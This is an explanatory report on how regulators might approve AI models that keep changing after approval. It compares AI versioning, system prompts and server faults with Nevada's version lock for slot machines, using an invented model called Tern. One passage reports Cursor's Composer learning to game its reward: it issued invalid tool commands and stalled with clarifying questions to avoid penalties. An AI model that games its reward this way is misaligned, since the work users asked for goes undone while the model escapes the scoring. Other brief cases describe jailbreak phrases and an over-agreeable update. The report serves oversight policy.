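# Certifying AI models that are continuously updated after approval

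## Why approval is difficult when a model keeps changing

An approval is a decision by a regulator, or another body with authority over a product, that the product may be sold or used. For an AI model, the decision rests on an evaluation in which testers give the model a set of tasks, record what it does and compare the results with a standard. A medical regulator might want to know how many cases of an eye disease an algorithm finds in photographs of patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. Testers of a chat model might send it a thousand requests for help with a crime and count how many it refuses.

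Test results describe the exact version of a model that was tested. Approval refers to that version, which is called the approved version. Developers acknowledge this limit in their system cards, the reports on testing and risk that they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models says that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and that test results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its scores for older models may differ from those published at launch, because the newer scores may come from later versions. Two different safety scores for the same model name can therefore both be correct.

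### Weights, checkpoints, prompts and hashes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 for others to run on their own computers, has roughly 120 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a checkpoint that other companies can build on.

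A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, made its coding model Composer 2.5 by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a model before any user input, such as "Answer briefly and never recommend a dose of medicine." Rewriting it can change how a model scores, even though the weights stay the same. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. When the company tested the model on its chat website, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

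A hash is a short fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice it changes if the file changes at all. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight in a model with 120 billion changes nearly all of those characters. Comparing hashes is a good way to check whether two files are identical, but it doesn't show how differently two models behave.

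### How often deployed models change

Cursor retrains its Composer model using data from customers' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. Daily Dose of Data Science, a site that teaches machine learning, dates the account to March 2026. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from rewards. Each round starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from customers' sessions with the current checkpoint, or version of the model. Cursor's software turns the customers' reactions into reward signals, and a training step then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs its own tests on the new checkpoint and deploys it if they show no significant regression.

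Jackson and colleagues give about five hours as the quickest time for a whole round, not the average. Running around the clock at that pace would produce nearly five new versions a day, and an outside evaluation that took two weeks would end up to 67 versions behind the model in use. Slowing down can also make the training work less well, because it works best on data from the same version it is adjusting. Older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

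In a comparison of versions on live users, these updates made the model's edits stay in the customer's code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. But training also taught Composer two bad habits. Cursor had at first discarded every training example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Because each round of training starts from the checkpoint already in service, the habit presumably grew across several versions, each of which had passed the company's tests.

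General chat models change less often than this, but in more ways. Between 10 January and 10 February 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five changes to the GPT-5.2 models in ChatGPT:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at its Standard and Light settings, and by mistake at Extended too |
| 22 January | Rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt |
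| 3 February | Cut the Standard thinking time again |
| 4 February | Restored the Extended thinking time |
| 10 February | Updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give more measured answers |

The mistaken cut lasted 25 days. During that time, a setting made the model in use differ from the one its developer meant to run.

Developers sometimes withdraw updates that turn out badly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and announced four days later that it had reverted the change because the model had become overly agreeable. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring found a rise in flagged content. Developers also do not always know what an update has changed. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that the company could not describe exactly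 how the responses differed.

Developers also release whole new models quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and a successor to Sol one week later. By 26 October the company had brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats, updated GPT-6 Pro and released GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list four launches in the seven weeks ending 9 November. The last was Claude Fable 5.2, which came ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1.

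When a company gives each new version of a model a new name, an overseer can at least see that something has changed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company releases each new version under a new model ID, the label software developers use to request a particular model, and never updates the weights behind an existing ID. But the software around the weights can still change under the same ID, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) and the logic that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

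People who use a chat app get less stability than software developers do. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompt in its apps, and for current models it publishes only one of the versions in use. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. All of these records come from the AI companies, which decide which changes to announce, so there are probably more changes than the records show.

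### The update problem

Medical regulators faced this difficulty before today's chat models existed. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues called it the "update problem". After judging a medical algorithm safe and effective, a regulator can authorise only the submitted version, or it can let the maker sell an algorithm that keeps learning. Drugs rarely force this choice because their ingredients stay the same from year to year.

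If an algorithm is frozen, the evidence behind its approval still applies to the product on sale, but the product can't improve. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) explains this drawback. At that time, every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared was "locked", which the agency defines as always giving the same result for the same input and not changing with use. A device that changed through use would probably have needed another review, and Gerke and colleagues expected makers to avoid updates for that reason. A review takes money and effort, and proposing an update signals that the product already on sale has a deficiency, which is awkward if the FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to decide.

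(The definition fits chat models badly. Most of them choose their words with some randomness, so even a model with frozen weights can answer the same question differently twice.)

Letting the algorithm change creates the opposite problem, because the regulator's evidence then describes a product that nobody is using. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* reprinted a warning from the researchers who wrote the *Science* article that subtle and often unrecognised updates "can cause large and costly mistakes".

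Gerke and colleagues doubt that rerunning the old tests on an updated model is enough when people act on its output. They accept that it could work for a fully autonomous system, which a regulator could retest on a reference set of patients or on simulated ones. To explain their doubt, they discuss a case posed by the FDA, in which a hospital monitor warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. The maker retrains it, and the new version catches the same share of cases with the same rate of false alarms, but 15 minutes earlier. The test results would show only an improvement, but staff may lose trust in an alarm that sounds so long before any visible trouble, and may begin to ignore it.

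The case is hypothetical, and Gerke and colleagues cite no trial of such an update. Their closest evidence is a study of introducing a tool, not updating one. It found that doctors did no better, and in some ways did worse, when they used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The study shows that testing software alone can mislead, but not how often an update that improves test scores makes results worse in practice.

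Locking a model does not fully protect the evidence for its approval. Babic and colleagues argue that the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, because conditions around the algorithm also change. Patients may come to differ from those in the test (covariate shift), or the link between a symptom and a disease may change (concept drift). Some models are also unstable and give very different results for two very similar patients.

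Overseers can respond in four broad ways. They can require a new approval for every version, a rule known as a version lock, which Nevada applies to slot machines. They can approve specified changes before the developer makes them, as the FDA now does through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). They can approve the developer's process for making and testing updates, and leave each update to the developer. Or they can monitor the model in use and step in when it goes wrong.

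Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to put most weight on monitoring and less on plans for future changes, which were still only an FDA proposal in 2019. Later events give their view some support, because monitoring exposed Composer's tendency to ask questions and the fault in o4-mini. But both models were already serving customers when their developers found the problems.

### An invented example

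Suppose a developer submits a chat model called Tern to a regulator. Testers send it 1,000 requests for dangerous help, and Tern refuses 980 of them. The regulator approves it on 1 March, and four changes follow.

| Date | Change to Tern | Who makes it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | A new system prompt, which tells Tern to be friendlier and to refuse less often | The developer | No |
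| 10 April | A lower-precision copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits (0.73182 becomes 0.73) and is cheaper to run | The developer | Yes, nearly all of them, very slightly |
| 5 May | A fine-tune on 20,000 of an insurance company's own customer conversations | The insurance company | Yes |
| 20 June | A retrained checkpoint, which the developer trains further on recent data and releases under the same name | The developer | Yes |

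An inspector who compared hashes of the weights would find nothing wrong on 15 March and a mismatch after each of the other changes. But the new system prompt, which tells Tern to refuse less often, could easily change the figure of 980 more than the lower-precision copy does. The insurance company may never have seen the test that produced that figure, and it has no obvious reason to think that its customer conversations have anything to do with requests for dangerous help.

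## What exactly has been approved: the weights, the model or the whole system

Tern's system prompt changed on 15 March, but its weights did not. Whether the approval still covers Tern depends on what the regulator approved on 1 March. It could have been a file, a way of behaving or a complete product, and people use "the same model" for all three.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

Two models are the same file if their weights match bit for bit, which a hash can confirm without any human judgement. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes Replicate, a company that runs models for other people and identifies each one by a hash of its contents. A tester who records the hash can check months later whether Replicate is still serving an identical copy.

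Two models have the same behaviour if their results on an agreed test differ by no more than an agreed amount, called the tolerance. Tern refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, so if the regulator allows a tolerance of one percentage point, a later version passes when it refuses between 970 and 990 of the same requests. The definition can't be applied until someone has chosen the test and the tolerance, and two versions that match on dangerous requests may differ widely in arithmetic. A chat model's answers also vary randomly, so testers need statistics to tell a real change from chance.

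Two deployments are the same system if every part that shapes the answers matches:

- the weights
- the system prompt
- the filters that block dangerous requests or answers
- the tools the model can use, such as web search
- the numerical precision, or how many digits the computer keeps in its calculations
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word
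- the routing of requests between models or servers

Tern's four changes come out differently under the three meanings:

| Change to Tern | Same file? | Same behaviour? | Same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Lower-precision copy | No | Probably | No |
| Insurance company's fine-tune | No | Unknown without a test | No |
| Retrained checkpoint | No | Unknown without a test | No |

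The law does not settle which meaning applies. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and the boundary between the two was often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained weights and its architecture (the design that determines how the weights combine), and that everything else belongs to the system. Under that definition, approval of a "model" would not cover the system prompt.

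The same product name does not guarantee the same weights, model or whole system. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while ten releases changed the model behind it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured the same openly available models at different hosting companies, warns that a matching name does not prove that two companies are running the same checkpoint.

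### Nevada's "control program"

Gambling regulators had to make this kind of distinction long before AI developers did. A slot machine contains software that picks random numbers and software that animates the display, and a regulator has much more reason to worry about the random numbers. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* separates the two with the term "control program", meaning any software that "affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss".

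The regulation lists ten kinds of software that count. Four produce the outcome by generating the random numbers, turning them into symbols or other parts of the game, working out whether the player has won, and paying the winnings. The other six handle recall of past games, accounts, money transactions with other equipment, checks that the machine's software is genuine, errors, and the operating system.

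Changes to a control program need the regulator's approval. The definition of a control program excludes graphics, sound and animation, unless the player needs them to understand the game or its outcome. A maker can therefore redraw a pirate character without approval, but needs approval to change the colour of the pirate's hat if that colour is the only sign that the player has won.

So Nevada sorts software by what it does. The state also uses a tolerance, but for a different purpose. When machines that take different stakes share a jackpot, the regulation requires a player's chances on them to be equivalent, meaning within 5% for expected value and 1% for return to player (RTP), the share of wagers that a game pays back over the long run. This rule compares linked machines with each other, so it does not let a maker alter an approved machine by up to 1%.

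A tolerance works well for slot machines because their makers can calculate the payback from the odds. Nevada requires every machine to have a "mathematically demonstrable" payback of at least 75%. Nobody can calculate Tern's refusal rate from its weights, so a regulator would have to estimate it by testing.

Applied to Tern, Nevada's approach would cover every part of the system that affects refusals, including the system prompt, the filters and the routing, but not the colour of the chat window. The exception for decoration is harder to apply to a chat model. A slot machine's animation and odds can be separate pieces of software, but a chat model uses the same weights to process instructions about tone and safety.

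### Identical weights with different instructions

Suppose two companies run Tern from the same file. The first uses the developer's system prompt. The second adds one paragraph to it: "Everyone who uses this service is a licensed locksmith. Answer questions about opening locks and safes in full." Of the regulator's 1,000 dangerous requests, 60 are about breaking into buildings. The first company's Tern refuses 980 of the 1,000, including all 60 about break-ins. The second company's Tern answers 55 of those 60 and treats the other requests the same way as the first, so it refuses 925.

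If the regulator approved a file, both companies have an approved product, but if it approved a behaviour with a tolerance of one percentage point, the second company doesn't. That result depends on the test, because the two would have scored the same if the regulator hadn't asked about locks. And if the second company's customers really are locksmiths, the extra answers may be what they need.

If "Greet the user by name." replaces the locksmith paragraph, the refusals stay at 980, but the system is no longer the one the regulator approved. An approval that covers only the file therefore allows the dangerous locksmith paragraph, but one that covers the whole system also blocks the harmless greeting instruction.

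Elon Musk's company xAI blamed changed instructions for three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m., someone made another unauthorised change, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's promise to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

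At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI's update to code that feeds Grok, rather than a rogue employee, brought back a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the trouble. In a post from Grok's account that Willison (2025) copied to a programming blog, the company named three, including one that told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and another that told it to match the tone of the post. Together they led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

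These instructions concern style, which is roughly a chatbot's equivalent of a slot machine's artwork, so a rule that exempted style would have exempted the cause of the incident. The evidence for that cause is xAI's own account, and other instructions were changing at the same time. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

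In a milder but better-measured case, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026. They limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the sentences on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the change did not affect the weights.

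### Faults that nobody intended

Even a system that matches its approved description can give different answers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and holds them to what it calls "strict equivalence standards". *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three server bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

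The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version of the service that could handle much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

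Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last one involved numerical precision. To choose the next word, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the server picks from the likely ones. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which word was most likely. Sometimes the server left out the most likely word. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024, and removing it in August exposed a deeper bug.

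None of this required a change to the weights or the system prompt. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On 9 September, the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), put the misrouting at "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which is a fair description of 0.8% but less so of 16%. The system would still have matched an approval that listed all its intended parts, because the faults lay in how the servers ran it. Only a check on the answers could have found them, and it would have needed to be more sensitive than Anthropic's tests.

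### When the tested model is not the released one

In the cases so far, the weights stayed the same and something around them changed. Sometimes the test was run on a different model to begin with.

LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced on 5 April that an "experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 there, but the version of Maverick it offered for download was a different one. The experimental version ranked second, while the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April after LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

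LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference, since The Decoder notes that models on the list often have almost the same score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private Meta models on LMArena in March alone. When a developer tests that many versions and publicises the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

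OpenAI's o3 is a less contentious case, because everyone involved said openly that the model had changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the same puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

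ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the preview and released versions of o3. For the release, OpenAI used a different model, added the ability to read images, cut the computing power available for each answer, changed the training data and tuned the model for chat. Nobody outside the company can say how much each difference contributed to the change in scores. The released o3's rise from 41% at low effort to 53% at medium effort is easier to explain, because only that setting changed. For the smaller o4-mini, the same change roughly doubled the score, from 21% to about 42%.

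Developers' published reports often don't say which version was tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI's customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall could not work out from the report which dated version produced the results. Of the nine developers they examined, only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, would require developers to state which tested versions were identical to the released one and which had all safeguards switched on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have them disclose whether their results came from a version other than the released one.

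### The case for approving whole systems

The system people use can do harm that its weights alone would not. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, an app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers and not the underlying model, because it found that the parts they had added drew out the obscene answers. Approving the weights would have had little bearing on what those parts did.

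Approving only the weights would also let a company pass a test with strict filters and then remove the filters. Filters already differ between sellers. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own developer service doesn't. A customer could therefore read test results for one product and buy the other.

The usual objection is that almost nothing would then stay approved for a week. Claude Code's history suggests this is close to true. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, changed how the tool stored the model's earlier reasoning on 26 March, and added the length limits on 16 April. It reversed or repaired these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April. The longest gap between these six changes, made over 47 days, was 22 days, and the last three gaps were 3, 6 and 4 days.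 The six all come from one report about complaints, so the full number must be higher.

Three of those six changes were repairs. If every change to a system needed a new approval, a company might have to leave a known fault in place while it waited. xAI also repaired Grok by changing its system prompt in July 2025, after Grok 4 started looking up Musk's opinions before answering (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). Every company that builds on a model can write its own system prompt, so one set of weights could become thousands of systems, each needing approval.

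The objection is a good argument against requiring a new approval after every change, but a much weaker one against describing the whole system when approving it. A regulator can record the system prompt, filters and settings used in the test, and decide separately which changes would end the approval. Nevada already does something like this with parts. Replacing a component with one the state has already approved does not count as a modification. An AI regulator could likewise test Tern with five different system prompts and let the developer switch among them.

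How much of the system matters also depends on what the approval is supposed to establish. Tern's 980 refusals are a result for the weights, the prompt and the filters together, and changing any of them may change the figure. If the regulator instead wants to know whether Tern could help someone make a weapon after an attacker has got past the filters, the test should leave the filters out. Developers sometimes test this way. Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability results for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Such a result stays useful when the developer rewrites the prompt or replaces a filter, but it could go out of date without any change to the weights if the developer gave the model better tools or, as with o4-mini, more time to think.

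## Approving one version at a time: how Nevada controls changes to slot machines

Under a version lock, approval covers one exact version of a product, and any relevant change needs new approval. Nevada's version lock for gambling machines comes from a statute, *NRS 463.305* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2020), which allows disciplinary action against anyone who operates a machine with a "significant modification" that the state has not approved.

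The Nevada Gaming Control Board's Regulation 14 contains the procedure for approving changes. The current text dates from August 2026, but the rules on modifying machines last changed in February. The Board's Chair makes most decisions. Since February, the Chair has also been able to approve an entirely new machine without sending it to the Nevada Gaming Commission, which adopts the regulations.

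### What counts as a modification

A modification is a change to an approved machine that "affects the manner or mode of play". That includes any change to a control program (software that affects whether a player wins or loses) and nearly any change to the theoretical hold (the share of wagers the house expects to keep). A machine with a return to player (RTP) of 92% has a hold of 8%.

The definition sets no minimum size for a change. Lowering the RTP from 92% to 91.9% is a modification, but redrawing every picture on the screen usually is not. Two narrow exceptions for changes in the hold cover certain jackpots that an attendant pays by hand and mechanical machines that still meet the state's minimum standards.

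The exemption for artwork has limits too. New pictures must still obey Nevada's ban on obscene themes and on themes taken from products meant for people under 21. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) typically class a new game theme on an approved platform as a modification. A maker could therefore redraw the pirate in a pirate game without approval, but would normally need approval to replace that game with one about space.

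If a change is large enough, the Chair can decide that the modified machine is a new one. The regulation sets no threshold and leaves the decision to the Chair's "sole and absolute discretion".

### From the laboratory to the Chair

Only a licensed manufacturer may modify a machine, and it needs the Chair's written approval first. The approval process normally begins at an independent testing laboratory, a private company registered with the state. The manufacturer pays the laboratory a fee that the two negotiate, so the laboratory has a reason to keep its customers happy. To limit that influence, Nevada bars laboratories from owning a stake in a manufacturer or helping to design its products, and requires them to use test methods that the Board has approved. If a laboratory hires someone from a manufacturer, then for a year that person can't test products they worked on there.

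In its report, the laboratory states under penalty of perjury that the product meets Nevada's requirements. The report gives the version numbers, the configuration tested and a hash of each file as it would appear once installed. The laboratory must also confirm that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software that it tested, and report any modification that the manufacturer failed to mention. A report like this on Llama 4 Maverick would have shown that LMArena had ranked a different version from the one Meta released.

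The manufacturer then describes every change to the Board in writing, in both technical and ordinary language. The Board does not accept a log exported from the manufacturer's programming tools. Until this year the manufacturer also had to send its software and source code, but *Updated Submission Standards and Forms* (Eberwein, 2026) announced that the Board no longer requires them. The Board therefore depends heavily on the laboratory, although the Chair can still demand up to two working machines, which the Board's staff may take apart or destroy.

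For a new machine, the Board's laboratory also writes an explanation of how the machine operates, without saying whether the state should approve it. The manufacturer then has 15 business days to correct the explanation or confirm it under penalty of perjury. The regulation doesn't repeat this step for modifications. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) also struck out a separate requirement for sworn statements about each modification, and the current regulation no longer contains it. But a company official must still sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, on the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Modification Approval Request Form*, that the description of the change is complete and accurate.

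Tern's developer could sign a similar form, listing what it had changed and what its tests had found. It would have more trouble with the explanation Nevada requires for a new machine. A slot machine's maker can describe exactly how the machine turns a random number into a win, but nobody can yet explain in that much detail how 120 billion weights produce a refusal.

### Field tests

The Chair may allow or require a trial of a modified machine in a casino for up to 180 days. During the trial, the manufacturer can't change the machine again without the Chair's written approval, so the results apply to a known version. The casino and the manufacturer may not play the machine.

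Most trials should be much shorter than 180 days. *Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*, which Barbee (2024) wrote as head of the Board's technology division, sets a default of 30 days. The division also estimates how many transactions it needs to observe. If it finds a fault, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to fix it, and the time this takes extends the trial. At the end, the manufacturer must supply a laboratory certificate for the final version, including any fixes.

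A manufacturer can ask for a longer trial, of up to 270 days, under a scheme called New Innovation Beta. The casino can then offer an unfinished product before a laboratory has certified it, but must tell players that it is unfinished. The manufacturer still needs the certificate before final approval.

Chat models could go through similar trials. A regulator could, for example, let a new version of Tern serve 1% of its users for 30 days. But Nevada's ban on further changes would be hard to follow. The five changes OpenAI recorded for GPT-5.2 earlier this year all came within 32 days, two of them on consecutive days.

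### Fees, review times and numbers

The Board charges $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a modification and $200 an hour after that. A ten-hour review of one component therefore costs $3,000, on top of the laboratory's fee. The Board charges $200 an hour to review a new machine, but the manufacturer has to deposit at least $13,000 in advance, enough for 65 hours. The Chair's decision to treat a modified machine as new can therefore be expensive.

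The Board set its current time limits after complaints about delay. In 2023, Governor Joe Lombardo spoke of a "logjam" in the Board's testing laboratory, according to Casole (2024), in *Nevada Gaming Commission Unveils Streamlined Approval Process for Gaming Technology*. The following year, Barbee promised decisions on modified machines within five business days, or within 60 calendar days if the Board wanted an inspection or a field test. Two days later, in *NODE Initiative*, Barbee (2024) cut the target to one business day for slot machine modifications that need neither an inspection nor a field test.

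These are targets, not measured times. The count starts when the application is complete, so it excludes the laboratory's work and the time the manufacturer spends correcting its paperwork.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technology division reviews about 2,000 new and modified machines and pieces of related equipment a year, or roughly eight every working day. The *Board Informational Report* (2026) lists the division's technical staff as six engineers, four auditors and five technicians, who also inspect machines in casinos. The annual total does not separate modifications from new products or show how many faulty changes the reviews caught.

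Cursor could produce almost as many versions of its Composer model alone, about 1,750 a year at its quickest pace. Nevada's basic fee for that many reviews would be a little over $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. Time would be the greater problem, because Nevada can decide in one day only after a laboratory has tested the machine. At Composer's quickest pace, a new version would be ready about every five hours, too soon for most laboratories to test the previous one.

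### Emergencies and online games

The Chair can orally approve a modification that is necessary to prevent cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written request. In practice, the manufacturer contacts the deputy chief of the technology division, who passes the case to the Chair. If the Chair agrees, the manufacturer receives an approval number by email and can install the fix. It must send the fix to a laboratory within 15 days of receiving the number.

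The fix must be limited to the main problem. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board, a manufacturer must remove any other changes it was developing at the same time. The Chair can waive minimum standards, such as the 75% payback, if a fix requires it, but a waiver does not itself approve the fix.

Nevada has loosened the lock further for online gambling systems and for equipment that supports gambling, such as accounting systems. In 2023 the Board introduced a scheme called Approval Categories for Equipment and Systems (ACES). Barbee described its aim as making Nevada's regulation of software more tolerant of risk, Vixio's *Streamlined Gaming Reforms Coming To Nevada* reports. Slot machines in casinos are not eligible. The four routes for changing a gaming device now look like this:

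| Route | Changes it covers | Needed before release | Laboratory's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any modification | The Chair's written approval | Certifies the change before the manufacturer applies |
| Emergency | A fix for cheating or a malfunction | The Chair's approval, which can be oral | Receives the fix within 15 days of approval |
| ACES Category 1 (online only) | Changes with no regulatory effect, such as tuning a database | A notice to the Board | Certifies the change afterwards; the manufacturer has 180 days to submit the result |
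| ACES Category 2 (online only) | Minor changes to regulated functions, such as how parts of the system communicate | The Board's approval | The same as in Category 1 |

Changes that affect gambling revenue or fairness to players still need full certification and approval first, as the Clark County Bar Association's *Gaming and Technology in Nevada* explains.

ACES depends on someone correctly judging that a change is minor before any laboratory has examined it. In Category 1, the manufacturer makes that judgement and can release the update as soon as it has sent the notice. The judgement can be wrong. For example, the routine change that worsened Anthropic's misrouting bug in August 2025 would probably have gone into one of the two lighter categories in an AI version of ACES.

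### After approval

A manufacturer or distributor must tell the Board in writing within three business days of learning that an approved machine no longer meets the state's requirements. The rule therefore doesn't help with faults the company hasn't noticed.

The Chair can revoke the approval of a machine or of a single modification. The grounds include failure to work as the manufacturer certified or as the state approved, inaccurate records of transactions, and failure to comply with current law. An unchanged machine can therefore lose its approval if the law changes. The manufacturer has 20 days to ask the full Board for a review and can then go to the Commission and the courts, but the revocation stays in force in the meantime. By statute, the Board may also order the machine's removal from the casino.

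The Nevada Gaming Control Board's regulation states: "Approval of a gaming device does not constitute certification of the device's safety." Approval means that a machine has met the state's gambling laws and technical standards, and that the Chair or the Commission has considered whether it fits public policy. If a regulator approved Tern on the same terms, the approval would mean that Tern had met the listed standards, including the one on refusals, but not that it was safe to use.

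### The argument for version lock

Regulation 14 doesn't contain an argument for locking versions, but one that fits its rules goes like this:

1. Evidence from a test covers only the version that was tested.
2. Nobody can tell how much a change will alter a product's behaviour from the size of the change.
3. So approval should lapse with any relevant change, until someone has tested the new version.

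The first premise is too strong. Tern's original 980 refusals are still some evidence about its lower-precision copy, and most engineers would expect a similar score. A more accurate premise is that a change weakens old evidence by an amount nobody knows until they run a test.

For AI, the evidence about the tested version is also weaker. Nevada asks manufacturers for the mathematics behind every paytable (the list of what each winning combination pays), but Tern's regulator has only a sample of 1,000 requests. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 requests, that test has about a 90% chance of missing it. Locking Tern would then preserve the fault along with everything the test measured.

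The second premise is easy to defend for slot machines. A game might have an RTP of 92% and a top prize of 1,000 credits for a one-credit bet, which a player wins once in 20,000 plays. That prize accounts for 5 percentage points of the RTP. If a programmer gets one digit wrong and enters the prize as 9,000 credits, it accounts for 45 points, the RTP rises to 132%, and the casino loses money on the average bet.

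The premise holds at least as well for AI, as the two sentences added to Claude Code's prompt showed. An engineer can see what the extra digit will do by comparing the two paytables, but comparing two sets of weights reveals very little about how a chat model's answers will differ. An update therefore shouldn't be exempt just because it is small. It may not need the full evaluation, though, since a regulator could run a short test first and order a longer one if the results looked different.

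The conclusion depends on which changes count as "relevant". Nevada can exempt most artwork, but the Grok incident showed that even instructions about style can matter in a chat model. If every change that might affect Tern's refusals counts, very few will be exempt.

The argument also holds only if running an untested version is worse than waiting. This is usually true for slot machines. If an approved machine works properly, players can keep using it while the Board considers the next version, and the delay costs the manufacturer some sales. But an approved AI model may be more dangerous than the update under review.

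### When delay blocks a safety fix

Suppose on 2 April a user discovers a phrase that makes Tern answer dangerous requests it normally refuses. That afternoon, the developer writes a filter that blocks the phrase, but a new evaluation takes 14 days. If people use the phrase 50 times a day, a strict version lock leads to 700 dangerous answers that the filter would have stopped.

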